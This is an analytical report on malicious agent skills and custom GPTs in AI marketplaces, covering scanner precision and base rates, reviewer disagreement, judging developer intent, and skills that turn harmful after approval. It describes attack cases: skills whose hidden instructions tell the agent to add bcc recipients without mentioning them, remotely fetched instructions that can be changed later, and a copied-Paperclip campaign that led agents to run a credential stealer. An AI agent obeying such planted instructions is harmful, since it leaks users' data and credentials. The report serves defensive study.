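Many scanners give each listing a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be before the scanner flags the listing. Shen and colleagues had to make this choice when they searched the GPT Store for listings that openly offered prohibited help. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score each listing three times for each type of prohibited help, then averaged the three scores.

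To choose a threshold, they selected 459 GPTs with scores of at least 0.5, taking 50 from each band of 0.05 and all 9 they had in the top band. Two researchers labelled these by hand. They then compared ten thresholds, including these five:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| 0.60 | 0.604 | 0.939 | 0.736 |
| 0.70 | 0.741 | 0.831 | 0.784 |
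| 0.80 | 0.774 | 0.532 | 0.631 |
| 0.90 | 0.814 | 0.208 | 0.331 |

Shen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.70, which had the highest F1 score. The rates imply that the sample contained 231 violations, and that this threshold caught 192 of them while flagging 67 acceptable GPTs. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have cut the false positives to 11 but caught only 48 violations.

The sample was useful for comparing thresholds but did not represent the store. About half of it consisted of violations, whereas Shen and colleagues eventually confirmed violations in 0.27% of their whole collection. The sample also contained no GPTs with scores below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.50 could not miss any violations in it and was guaranteed perfect recall.

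In the full collection, the researchers confirmed 65% of the GPTs that passed the 0.70 threshold. That is lower than the 74% precision in the test, partly because a GPT now counted only if both researchers agreed.

Sometimes no alert threshold works well. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's rule-based scanner on 80 malicious and 60 honest skills, and the median number of alerts was one in both groups. Flagging every skill with at least one alert caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the honest ones. A threshold of two alerts would have missed at least half of the malicious skills.

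### Why most flags can be wrong

The false-positive rate is the share of honest listings that a scanner flags. The earlier example of a scanner with poor precision assumed that 1% of listings were malicious, but the share in a real marketplace may be much lower.

Take the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed among 98,380, and assume for now that there were no others. A scanner with 95% recall would flag about 149 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would also flag about 4,911 of the 98,223 honest skills. Its precision would be:

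149 ÷ (149 + 4,911) = 2.9%

Reviewers would have to examine about 34 flagged skills to find each malicious one. At ten minutes per skill, the whole queue would take one person about 21 working weeks, and more skills would arrive in the meantime.

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A scanner that caught all 157 malicious skills, with the same false-positive rate, would have a precision of 3.1%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would raise precision to 13%. The rate would have to fall to about 0.15%, or one honest skill in 660, for half of the flags to be right. For nine in ten to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 17 skills in the collection.

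Even if ten times as many skills were malicious, only about 24% of the scanner's flags would be correct.

This problem often doesn't show up in published tests because they use equal numbers of malicious and honest skills. Wang and colleagues used 100 of each, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) used 117 of each. In such a test, the scanner with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 95%. A marketplace that wants to know how many of its alerts will be right should combine the false-positive rate with an estimate of how rare malicious listings are.

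### How common malicious skills are

Estimates of that rarity range from nearly half of all skills to fewer than 1 in 600, largely because they count different things:

| Share of skills | Where | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 46.8% | ClawHub | Skills that the marketplace's scanners reported as suspicious |
| 23% | skills.sh | Skills that the marketplace's scanners reported as suspicious |
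| 6% | SkillsDirectory | Skills that the marketplace's scanner reported as suspicious |
| 13.4% | ClawHub | Skills in which Snyk's scanner found at least one critical issue |
| 1.9% | ClawHub | Skills that Snyk's researchers confirmed as malicious |
| 0.27% | Seven marketplaces | Skills that Wang and colleagues flagged and then confirmed as malicious |
| 0.16% | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed after a trial run and manual review |

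Holzbauer and colleagues' marketplace figures count alerts, which are often mild warnings. *After the Party* (2026), a later study of ClawHub, found that the marketplace's AI scanner had labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and only one malicious, while VirusTotal had labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. The 46.8% figure for ClawHub therefore does not measure the share of malware on the marketplace.

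Scanners also tend to flag different skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, but 6,032 of those were flagged by just one scanner, and all five flagged only 33. A marketplace that treats one flag as enough will therefore report more suspicious skills as it adds scanners. The three scanners that skills.sh used flagged 13.8%, 7.7% and 3.8% of the skills they checked.

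The two Snyk figures come from the same scan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined 3,984 skills in early February 2026 and found critical issues (hidden instructions, malicious code or suspicious downloads) in 534. They confirmed 76 skills as malicious but did not have time to review every flag, so the status of many of the others is unknown. They ran the scan during the ClawHavoc campaign and counted copies published under different names as separate skills.

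Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level tests caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. Neither result is strong evidence of how the tests would perform on the rest of a marketplace. The researchers found the malicious skills by reviewing their own scanner's flags, so the comparison could not reveal attacks that the scanner missed altogether. Zero false positives among 100 skills is also consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, or 300 false alarms per 10,000 honest skills. The researchers acknowledge that the results hold only for their hand-picked test set. When Guo and colleagues tested Snyk's scanner on a larger and more varied collection, it caught 28.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 2.1% of the honest ones.

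The 0.16% figure is probably too low, because the trial runs missed delayed attacks and the detection software may also have missed others. When Wang and colleagues tried Liu and colleagues' software on 100 malicious skills from ClawHub, it caught 9. They point out that its makers designed it for a survey, not as a general scanner. The two collections also contained different attacks, so multiplying 0.16% by eleven to correct for missed skills would not give a reliable estimate.

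### Checking a skill against its project

Reviewers can rule out some false alarms by looking at the project a skill belongs to. A skill that reads access keys and contacts a server may seem dangerous on its own, but it makes sense inside a large, well-documented project for managing that server. Holzbauer and colleagues used this kind of context to reduce their 2,887 flagged cases to 15.

The researchers started with 8,153 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analysis, based on GPT-5.3, considered risky. They drew a random sample of 3,000 and could copy the surrounding GitHub project for 2,887 of them. An AI model then read extracts from each project and judged whether the skill matched the project's subject, code and documentation, and whether the project itself looked malicious. The researchers combined this assessment with facts such as the project's age, size and popularity.

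Fifteen skills (0.52%) remained suspicious. Each fitted its project, but the project looked suspicious and was not a security tool. The check cost about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it on every flagged listing.

Most of the alerts had a plausible innocent explanation, but Holzbauer and colleagues had no reliable list of malicious projects to check this result against. They reviewed a random sample of 20 projects by hand. Two were no longer available, and both reviewers judged the other 18 harmless. Even if 10% of the projects were malicious, a sample that small could easily include none of them.

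An attacker could also defeat the check by building a convincing project around a malicious skill. The model read at most three code files per project and 100 lines per file, so it could miss harmful code elsewhere. In 121 of the 2,887 cases, the project provided weak context because it was immature or had little connection to the skill. The analysis left out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place, because skills there have no linked GitHub project. The 0.52% therefore doesn't measure the share of scanner alerts on ClawHub that are correct.

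### Malicious skills that marketplaces had not removed

Wang and colleagues built MalSkills to catch attacks spread over several files, like the one in the remote-access skill. It uses rules and an AI model to find sensitive operations, such as opening a credentials file or sending data. It then checks whether information from one operation reaches another, and uses the AI model to judge whether the whole sequence is malicious.

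MalSkills needs both its rules for finding sensitive operations and the AI model that makes the final judgement. On the test with 100 malicious and 100 honest skills, it caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the honest ones. It caught only 27 malicious skills without the rules, and wrongly flagged 49 honest ones without the model's judgement. The rules found most of the evidence, and the model was much better than the rules at identifying when that evidence had an innocent explanation.

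The researchers then scanned 150,108 distinct skills from seven marketplaces, and MalSkills flagged 620. Two researchers reviewed each flagged skill, with a third to settle disagreements, and confirmed 400 as malicious. Precision was 65%, down from 95% in the test. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarity of malicious skills.

Malicious skills are so rare that, at the test's false-positive rate of 5%, MalSkills would have flagged about 7,500 honest skills and only about 5% of its flags would have been right. It actually flagged 220, or 0.15%, which is the very low rate that the earlier calculation required. One likely reason for the difference is that the honest skills in the test were popular, and popular skills may install software and automate tasks more often than the average skill. Scanner tests can therefore overstate false alarms, at least when they use popular skills.

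Of the 400 confirmed skills, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, all of which already scanned their listings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scanners were not enough to keep malicious skills out. The scanners may have flagged some of the 262, however, because a marketplace can mark a skill as suspicious and leave it available. The marketplaces had not yet confirmed the reports when the researchers published their results.

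MalSkills's flags were much more reliable on some marketplaces than others. The reviewers confirmed 230 of its 252 flags on ClawHub but only 25 of 97 on SkillsDirectory. Many of the false alarms were skills that installed software from the internet or used a password to reach an outside service. Reviewers often had to inspect the program that such a skill would download to tell whether the skill was safe. Nobody reviewed the other 149,488 skills in the seven marketplaces, so the number of malicious skills that MalSkills missed is unknown.

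### The best scanners of late 2026

The largest public test for these scanners is MalSkillBench, which Guo and colleagues released in June 2026. It contains 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated for the test, and the 4,000 most downloaded benign skills from ClawHub. Ou and colleagues used it in September to compare their system, SkillLite, with other scanners.

The last column of this table applies each scanner's results to a marketplace where 0.16% of skills are malicious. The figures for SkillLite and SkillWard come from Ou and colleagues, and the others from Guo and colleagues.

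| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with AI model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| SkillLite | 86.9% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| SkillWard | 60.7% | 0.8% | 11% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

Sentry's scanner had the best F1 score in the first test, and SkillLite had the best in the second. A marketplace that automatically removed everything Sentry's scanner flagged would lose almost a quarter of its most popular honest skills. One that relied on VirusTotal would bother very few honest developers but leave most malicious skills in place. SkillLite is considerably better than both, but most of its flags would still be wrong. It also did less well on real attacks, catching 73.7% of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues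 had confirmed. SkillWard caught only 7.1% of them.

The projections in the last column are rough, and probably pessimistic for most of these scanners, because a marketplace's ordinary skills may cause fewer false alarms than its most popular ones. VirusTotal is an exception because the honest skills in MalSkillBench had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. VirusTotal's low false-positive rate therefore partly reflects how Guo and colleagues chose those skills. *After the Party* compared ClawHub's three scanners with a separately checked set of judgements about which listings deserved a flag, and VirusTotal had the lowest precision, at 51%. The AI scanner had the highest recall, but found only 61% of the listings that deserved a flag.

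Scanners can also rank very differently depending on which malicious skills they are tested on. On the skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from ClawHub, most of which delivered known malware, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. A marketplace that tested scanners only on past attacks might choose one that catches similar attacks but often misses new kinds.

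The AI model inside a scanner causes similar swings. With an AI model added, Cisco's scanner flagged 23% of honest skills in a test by Wang and colleagues, 37% in one by Guo and colleagues, and 67% in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. The three tests used different skills as well as different models. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) separates the two effects more clearly. On one set of skills, AI-Infra-Guard caught 73% of the malicious ones with the model Qwen3.6 but 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4. On another set, it caught 97% with DeepSeek-V4. A claim that a scanner catches 97% of attacks therefore means little unless the seller also names the model and the test.

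Some apparent errors are mistakes in the tests. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* traced 65 supposed misses to six skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. The study found no harmful payload in any of them. Four contained invisible characters, and the other two lacked the malicious content they were supposed to have. Tests may also mislabel malicious skills as safe. *SkillScreen* (2026), which tests a scanner built for high recall, reports a false positive on a skill that helps users find other skills. However, the skill also sends the name of the user's computer to an outside address, and GPT-5.5 flagged it too.

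Combining scanners can fill some gaps. SkillScreen consistently caught 346 of the 419 malicious skills GPT-5.5 had missed, including one that required the user's agent to run a "warm-up" script without asking for confirmation. But when the researchers trained SkillScreen five times with different random starting points, all five versions missed the same 42 malicious skills. The missed skills included an email tool that claimed control over all the user's mail and added bcc recipients, much like the one Liu and colleagues had found months earlier.

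## Why reviewers struggle to judge intent

Even a scanner that noticed everything in a listing would leave reviewers with a harder question, which is what the developer meant to do. Intent-level misuse is abuse that depends on this purpose, which the listing's text or code may not reveal. The argument that inspection cannot always detect it has four steps:

1. Many marketplace rules depend on a developer's purpose.
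2. Reviewers see only text, code and samples of behaviour.
3. The same text, code and behaviour can fit an honest purpose or a dishonest one.
4. Reviewers therefore cannot settle some cases by inspection.

Many rules depend on purpose. The summary of OpenAI's 2024 rules that Shen and colleagues used defined malware as code designed to disrupt, damage or break into a computer, and it included monitoring someone without their consent among privacy violations. A reviewer cannot apply either rule without knowing what the code is for or what the monitored person agreed to. Other rules are simpler to apply because motive doesn't matter. For example, a betting assistant breaks a ban on gambling whatever its developer intended.

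A marketplace can avoid some of the difficulty by writing rules about conduct. If it bans skills that send passwords to an undisclosed address, reviewers need to determine only what a skill does. But such a rule treats a thief and a careless developer alike, even though they call for different responses. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a skill as malicious only if it showed signs of intentional abuse, and left out accidental bugs.

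### A backup tool and a data thief

Suppose two skills each collect files from the user's computer and upload them to a server, but one is a backup tool and the other steals data. Wang and colleagues point out that reading files and using the network are not malicious in themselves. Their scanner traces sensitive data through a skill, but this would not distinguish the two, because a backup tool is also supposed to upload the user's files.

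Reviewers could start with what each skill discloses. An honest developer would say which files the tool copies and where they go, but a thief can disclose a lot too. Etteib and colleagues found a skill that posed as a secure backup for credentials and uploaded the user's private keys. Another claimed to prepare software projects for release. Its description mentioned an upload to "team shared storage" and said the whole process would run without further approval. The skill then collected every file in the project that was likely to contain a credential. Users of either skill could have expected an upload, but not one to an attacker.

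Consent also helps reviewers judge intent. A good backup tool lets the user choose the folders and asks before the first upload, whereas the release tool sent everything without a confirmation prompt. But honest backup tools also run unattended, since few people want to approve a copy every night, so what matters is whether the user knowingly agreed at the start.

Where a skill sends a user's files often helps reviewers judge the developer's intent. If the files go only to a storage account that the user owns, the developer gains nothing from them. If they go to the developer's own server, the skill may be stealing them or providing an ordinary backup service. Reviewers can check whether the skill encrypts the files with a key that only the user holds, which would prevent the developer from reading them. Without that protection, reviewers can't tell from the code what happens to the files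 after they are sent.

The developer's other listings may help reviewers judge intent. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills, 19 skills in total. The skills in each group came from seemingly unrelated developers but relied on the same attackers' infrastructure. They consider this pattern the most reliable sign of malice when scanning a whole marketplace. A backup company might also publish several skills that use one server, but it would have little reason to publish them under unrelated names.

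Reviewers could judge intent in many cases from what a tool collects and where it sends the data. If a tool asks first and copies chosen folders to the user's own account, its developer is very probably honest. A developer whose tool sends private keys to a server shared by several supposedly unrelated developers is very probably dishonest. Intent is harder to judge when a new developer has one listing, a vague description and their own server. A reviewer could read every line of the code and still not know what the developer will do with the files.

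### What happened when people judged

Two researchers on Shen and colleagues' team judged custom GPTs by their names, descriptions and sample questions. They agreed on only 81.70% of the 459 GPTs in the sample used to choose a threshold and 85.66% of the 3,166 GPTs that passed it, even though they were looking for developers who openly advertised something prohibited.

Two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

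κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Shen and colleagues do not report kappa, but their other figures allow an estimate. About half of the 459 GPTs were violations, so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa was about 0.63. Violations were more common in the second round, which raises chance agreement to about 60% and gives a kappa of about 0.64. The reviewers were hardly more consistent in the second round, even though their percentage agreement was higher.

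Liu and colleagues' two reviewers had more evidence, including each skill's code and a record of its behaviour in a sandbox. They rated their confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 3 (definite), and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both ratings were at least 2. They did not confirm 605 of the 762 skills they reviewed (79%). Most of the 605 were honest tools, such as password managers, diagnostic tools for developers and security testing programs. A smaller number contained inactive or unfinished code that did nothing harmful during the test.

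Most of the skills that looked dangerous both when read and when run still had an innocent explanation, or at least there was no proof that their developers meant harm.

These reviewers agreed much more often, with a kappa of 0.89. They resolved nine disagreements only after further evidence, such as network recordings that showed credentials leaving the sandbox. More evidence about conduct can therefore sometimes settle doubt about intent. But the reviewers' agreement does not prove that they were right. The same two people had defined the warning patterns used to select the skills, so they probably shared assumptions about what a malicious skill looks like.

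Etteib and colleagues' reviewers had a harder time. They read 359 flagged skills without running them and reached the following judgements:

| Judgement | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Attack or security-testing tool | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Still disputed | 121 |

Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83% for their scanner, but that figure excludes security tools and disputed cases. The 131 malicious skills make up only 36% of all 359 flagged skills. The share would be 70% if every disputed skill were malicious, and 92% if the security tools were counted as malicious too. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary is ambiguous and that stricter or more lenient reviewers would have produced a different figure.

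The 121 disputed skills support the claim that inspection sometimes fails. A trial run or information about the developers might have settled some of these disputes, so they do not show that a third of flagged skills are impossible to judge.

AI reviewers disagree as well. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models check the 20 most downloaded skills on ClawHub using the same procedure. The models could approve a skill, reject it, or mark it "conditional", meaning it had minor discrepancies or needed human review. GPT-5.2-Codex marked one skill conditional, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked nine. All eight models had doubts about the same skill, which is some evidence that it had a real problem. For the other skills, there was no answer key, so the comparison can't show whether Claude noticed more real problems or was just more suspicious.

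### Language, culture and near-identical wording

A reviewer sometimes misunderstands a listing before even considering intent. Shen and colleagues found GPTs named after an Indonesian gambling site and a Canadian pornographic video service. The names would mean nothing to someone who had never heard of these sites. The reviewers used Google Translate for languages they did not know, but a translation does not show what a brand sells or what a slang term implies.

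About 85% of the GPTs that Shen and colleagues confirmed as violations were in English. Korean stood out among the other languages, with 6.3% of the violations but only 2.1% of ordinary GPTs. The researchers suggest that Korean-language developers were more inclined to make fraud GPTs. The gap could also have come from a few prolific developers, or from differences in how the AI model and the reviewers understood Korean listings.

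Intent is also hard to judge when listings with opposite purposes use almost the same words, as with an assistant that detects AI-generated fake news and one that generates fake news. Shen and colleagues tried two programs that measure how closely a listing's meaning resembles a description of prohibited content. At their best settings, both had 100% recall and 50% precision. About half the GPTs in the sample were violations, so flagging every listing would have given the same result.

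GPT-4o mini did better, with 74% precision and 83% recall, but its precision fell to 66% when the researchers asked for a "confidence score" instead of a "risk score".

To see where the model went wrong, the researchers examined 120 GPTs that it had flagged but people had cleared. Of these, 63 showed no apparent misuse, 22 involved games or fiction, and 9 said too little to judge. The other 26, more than a fifth of the sample, were built to prevent the kind of abuse they were flagged for, for example by detecting scams.

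Reviewers who fully understand a listing may still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Shen and colleagues note that people in one culture may tolerate content that people in another consider harmful, and suggest consulting regional experts. An expert could explain how local users would understand a listing but might not know what the developer intended, and the marketplace would still have to decide whether to apply one standard everywhere.

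### Concealment as evidence

Reviewers may not need to guess at a developer's motives if dishonest developers reveal themselves by hiding what their products do. Liu and colleagues make this argument about skills, pointing to undocumented behaviour in 115 of the 157 malicious skills (73.2%). They argue that honest developers "have no reason to hide functionality", and consider comparing a skill's documentation with its behaviour the most effective way to find malicious ones.

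Undocumented behaviour appeared in 73.2% of the malicious skills, which is a good reason to look for it. But a reviewer cannot infer from this figure alone how often undocumented behaviour indicates malice, because that also depends on how often honest developers leave things out. The other 42 malicious skills had no undocumented behaviour, so good documentation does not show that a skill is safe.

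Honest developers leave things out of their tools' descriptions fairly often, judging by tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind ChatGPT's connected apps. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, the programs that provide the tools. They found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and about 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. People checked a sample of 200 reported mismatches and confirmed 192.

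Most of these mismatches did not involve hiding anything. The most common type, at 35.4%, was a description that promised more than the code could do. But 24.8% were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere. These affected about 470 tools, or nearly 3% of those with a description. Some of the remaining mismatches were also undeclared functions, so the share of tools that did something undisclosed was probably higher.

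Shi and colleagues use a weather tool to illustrate the problem. Its description mentions only forecasts, but its code also saves the city the user asked about, updates a profile of the user and reports the request to an analytics service. The developer may want this information to personalise later recommendations and may never have thought to mention collecting it. A user might reasonably object, but the omission doesn't prove that the developer meant to steal data.

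Descriptions also go out of date when developers change the code and forget to update the text. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, found 3,449 cases in which the description of a tool's input did not match how the tool worked. It attributes this pattern to developers who write the code first and the description last. In Shi and colleagues' collection, 2,170 tools had no description at all, possibly because some developers did not realise that their software kit generated descriptions from comments in the code.

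Neither study shows that all these developers were honest. Shi and colleagues counted mismatches regardless of intent, and a few could be deliberate. But if nearly all developers are honest, as the rarity of confirmed malicious skills suggests, even a low rate of innocent omissions could account for most undocumented behaviour. If 3% of the non-malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' collection did something undocumented, there would be about 2,950 of them, compared with 115 malicious ones. Honest developers would then have made about 96% of the skills with undocumented behaviour. This is only an illustration, because the 3% comes from MCP tools rather than skills.

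Liu and colleagues' review also suggests that undocumented behaviour is not enough to establish intent. Contacting an undocumented address was one reason for sending a skill to the two reviewers, so the 605 unconfirmed skills may include some that did this. The researchers do not say how many.

Active steps to hide something are better evidence of intent to deceive than an omission. The email skill that copied messages to an outsider included instructions for the agent not to ask permission or mention the extra recipient. A developer who only forgot to update a description has no reason to write such instructions. Deliberately scrambled code is weaker evidence, because some honest developers scramble code to stop competitors from copying it.

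Combinations of actions can also reveal more than single ones. Among the 157 malicious skills, 101 collected credentials, and 58 of these (57%) also sent data to an outside address. Of the 56 that did not collect credentials, 21 (38%) sent data out. Liu and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio, which would be 1 if the two actions were unrelated:

(58 × 35) ÷ (43 × 21) ≈ 2.2

Thirty-five skills neither collected credentials nor sent data out, and 43 collected credentials without sending data out. Liu and colleagues conclude that doing both indicates an intent that neither action reveals alone.

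The calculation includes only malicious skills, so it shows that some of them tend to combine the two actions, but not that honest skills rarely do. Any honest tool that logs in to an online service may also read an access key and send it. In addition, 85 of the 157 malicious skills came from one developer's template, so they are not independent examples. Researchers would need to count the same combinations in honest skills to find out which ones distinguish skills that steal.

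Some combinations of behavior are hard to explain innocently. A weather skill has no legitimate reason to read the keys to unrelated accounts, send them to an undisclosed address and tell the agent not to mention it. Intent is harder to judge in a backup tool, because its stated job already explains why it reads private files and uploads them.

### What short tests miss

A trial run shows what a skill did, but not what it would do later. Liu and colleagues limited their trial runs to 60 seconds. A legitimate backup tool scheduled for two in the morning might do nothing in that time, and so might a malicious skill that waits until the user is asleep to steal data. One confirmed malicious skill was designed to download a second harmful program only outside working hours, and only on a computer that appeared to be in live business use and gave the skill full administrative control.

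Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of their 4,130 unconfirmed skills and reported dormant triggers in 93.2%, meaning conditions the test had not met. In an appendix, they call the same group "dormant malware".

The paper does not establish that these skills were malicious. A trigger is only a condition for doing something, and legitimate software often uses triggers, for example to run a monthly report. The researchers did not observe these skills doing anything harmful, although they had required evidence of harmful behaviour before confirming the original 157. If 93.2% of the 4,130 skills were malware, the collection would contain about 3,850 more malicious skills, about 25 times the number confirmed.

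The breakdown is also hard to reconcile with the earlier review. The 4,130 skills include the 605 that the reviewers had examined but not confirmed, so a random sample of 413 should contain about 60 of those. Most of the 605 were honest tools, yet the researchers classified only 4.9% of the sample, about 20 skills, as legitimate security tools. Another 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. The three groups cover the whole sample, and none of them includes ordinary skills that read an access key for a good reason. The safest reading is that the short test left most of these skills unresolved.

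Longer tests would catch more delayed attacks, but they would leave some questions about the developer's purpose unanswered. If a backup tool uploaded a folder on the third night of testing, reviewers would learn where the files went but not whether the developer opened them.

### What a marketplace can see

Outside researchers produced most of the evidence in this section, and they usually see less than the marketplace does. Shen and colleagues estimated that messaging every custom GPT once would take four to six years. They seem to have assumed a single paid account, which at the time could send 40 messages every three hours, or 320 a day. At that rate, one account would have needed about six and a half years to reach all 755,297 GPTs, and the team's four accounts would have needed about 19 months. Even then, one message would have revealed little about a GPT that misbehaved only in response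 to certain requests.

This limit applies to outsiders. OpenAI set the message limit and could test its own store without it. It could also read each GPT's instructions, so it did not need to guess the GPT's purpose from its name or description. The instructions field was empty in the records that Shen and colleagues collected, and they had to extract the jailbreak from the border-crossing GPT's instructions.

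Shen and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI ask suspicious GPTs prohibited questions and compare their answers with the original model's. The test of 782 GPTs showed that this comparison helps separate what the developer added from what ChatGPT would have done anyway.

Outsiders can usually read the same agent skill files as the marketplace. The marketplace's advantage is its other records, which Liu and colleagues say may include user reports, download logs and a developer's history. These records could help reviewers judge the backup tool. Several users might report stolen accounts soon after installing it, or account records might link its developer to a skill that the marketplace had already removed. Etteib and colleagues designed their scanner to work without such information because users also get skills from places that don't keep it. A marketplace might therefore be able to resolve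 some cases that their reviewers could not.

Neither a marketplace nor an outside researcher can normally see inside a developer's server. If a backup skill stores users' files there in readable form, its developer could run an honest service for a year and then start copying the files for their own use, without changing the skill's text, code or behaviour on the user's computer.

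## What happens after approval

A reviewer would have been right to approve that backup skill on its first day, but users would have been wrong to rely on that approval a year later. Approval applies only to the product as it was when reviewed, and the developer can later rewrite a web page that the product depends on, change a service on their own server, or publish a new version.

### What can change

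Some skills have the agent fetch further instructions from a website. Reviewers see only what the page contains on the day they look. If the developer rewrites the page later, the skill's files stay the same, so checking them again won't reveal the change. In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated this weakness with a harmless fake skill that reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) attributes that figure to AIR alone.

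Estimates of how many skills have this weakness vary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside content that could control the agent. AIR scanned 142,836 skills and found that 17,822 (12%) took instructions from at least one outside source, with no reason to trust that those instructions would stay the same. According to Li and colleagues, those skills had been installed 6.7 million times in total. AIR has a commercial interest in the problem because it is launching its own skill marketplace.

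Both figures count skills that depended on changeable content, whether or not anyone used that weakness in an attack. Among the skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, 21% had the weakness, or about 16. The 2.9% on ClawHub is about 115 skills, so most skills with the weakness were not among the confirmed attacks.

Reviewers can check even less when the code stays on the developer's server, as with connected apps. Even when a scan could detect a change, users may not learn of it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to tools that use the Model Context Protocol, warns that the programs connecting to these tools do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. Server changes after approval were a problem before AI marketplaces existed. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), researchers who examined over 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant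 Alexa listed such changes among the store's problems.

New versions can also make a trusted product harmful. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a real case in which a connected tool became malicious after users had come to trust it. People who ran the latest version, which is common practice, unknowingly began leaking the contents of their emails. An outsider who takes over an abandoned repository can publish a harmful version in the same way.

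Most new versions are honest, however. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub and 750,898 recorded changes, about nine per skill. They left out skills with three or fewer recorded changes, so the average across all skills is probably lower. Developers mostly added to their instructions or refined them. The skills that changed frequently were mostly a small group of complex ones that had to keep up with the projects they belonged to. A marketplace that treated every change as suspicious would spend most of its time reviewing ordinary maintenance.

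A developer's stated reason for a change also doesn't help much in judging its effect. Huang and colleagues compared scanner warnings before and after changes meant to improve security, and only a small fraction of the changes lowered the reported risk.

### Copied skills that turned harmful

The best-documented case of a change after listing is a campaign against users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, traces the campaign day by day.

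On July 2, 2026, the attacker registered a lookalike web address, set up a GitHub organisation with a similar name, and copied Paperclip's whole public project, including its skills. By July 5, the copied skills were on skills.sh, and one already showed 2,264 installations. Their files were identical to the legitimate ones, so a reviewer who approved them that day would have judged their contents correctly.

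The next day, the attacker added harmful code to the copied Paperclip software but did not change the skills. The skills became harmful on July 11, when the attacker put a new setup guide in seven places in the project. An agent that followed the guide would download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and the agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

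The listings kept their names and installation counts throughout. On the day they turned harmful, the leading skill was eighth on the skills.sh trending list. If Vercel's automated review was running in July, it probably passed the altered skills. The review removes suspicious skills from the rankings, and these were still trending when Zenity Labs noticed them late on August 1.

By then, the skills' counters added up to more than 1.7 million installations. Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were. The site counts installations rather than people, and the total combines several related skills, so someone who installed six of them on two computers could add 12 to it.

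Some installations also took place before July 11, while the skills were still clean. These were probably a minority, since the trending list that day showed 46,600 installations for six of the skills. Even a harmful version did nothing until the agent followed the setup guide or ran the altered software. Nobody has established whether this attacker also inflated the counts, as the ClawHavoc attackers did.

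The 1.7 million figure better measures how popular the skills appeared. Anyone browsing skills.sh in late July would have seen heavily used products near the top of a list. The skills had gained some of that reputation while their files were still harmless.

### From discovery to removal

Discovery can take much longer than everything that follows it. The Paperclip attacker also put the password-stealing program in two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Outsiders spotted the first package in less than two hours and the second within one hour, while the harmful skills on skills.sh lasted about three weeks. The program was easier to recognise inside a package than behind a written instruction to download it, which may explain part of the difference. Security companies and volunteers have also watched PyPI for years, and one of the reports about the first package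 came from Amazon's automated scanner.

Other skills have lasted longer. Zenity (2026) describes one that went undetected for several months, was installed more than 250,000 times and became one of the 150 most popular skills on a leading registry. Zenity announced this finding while launching its own skill-testing service, so it had a reason to stress what other scanners miss.

The finder then has to reach someone who can remove the skill. A skill listed on skills.sh has its files on GitHub, so Zenity Labs had to alert both Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Each company then had to decide whether the report was right. They removed the listings and the repositories behind them within 12 hours.

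Reports do not always lead to removal. In February 2026, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious skills still available on ClawHub, some of which followed patterns that they or OpenSourceMalware had already made public. Beurer-Kellner's team took this as a sign that marketplaces lacked a practical way to use outside researchers' findings. *ClawHub Security Signals* describes a similar problem in browser extension stores, where offending extensions stay available after someone has discovered them.

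Delisting a product stops people from finding it through the marketplace but does not remove the copies they already have. Zenity Labs warns that the harmful Paperclip instructions may remain in other people's repositories, on sites that collect skills, and on users' machines. TechRadar reported that people who had installed the skills needed to remove them by hand.

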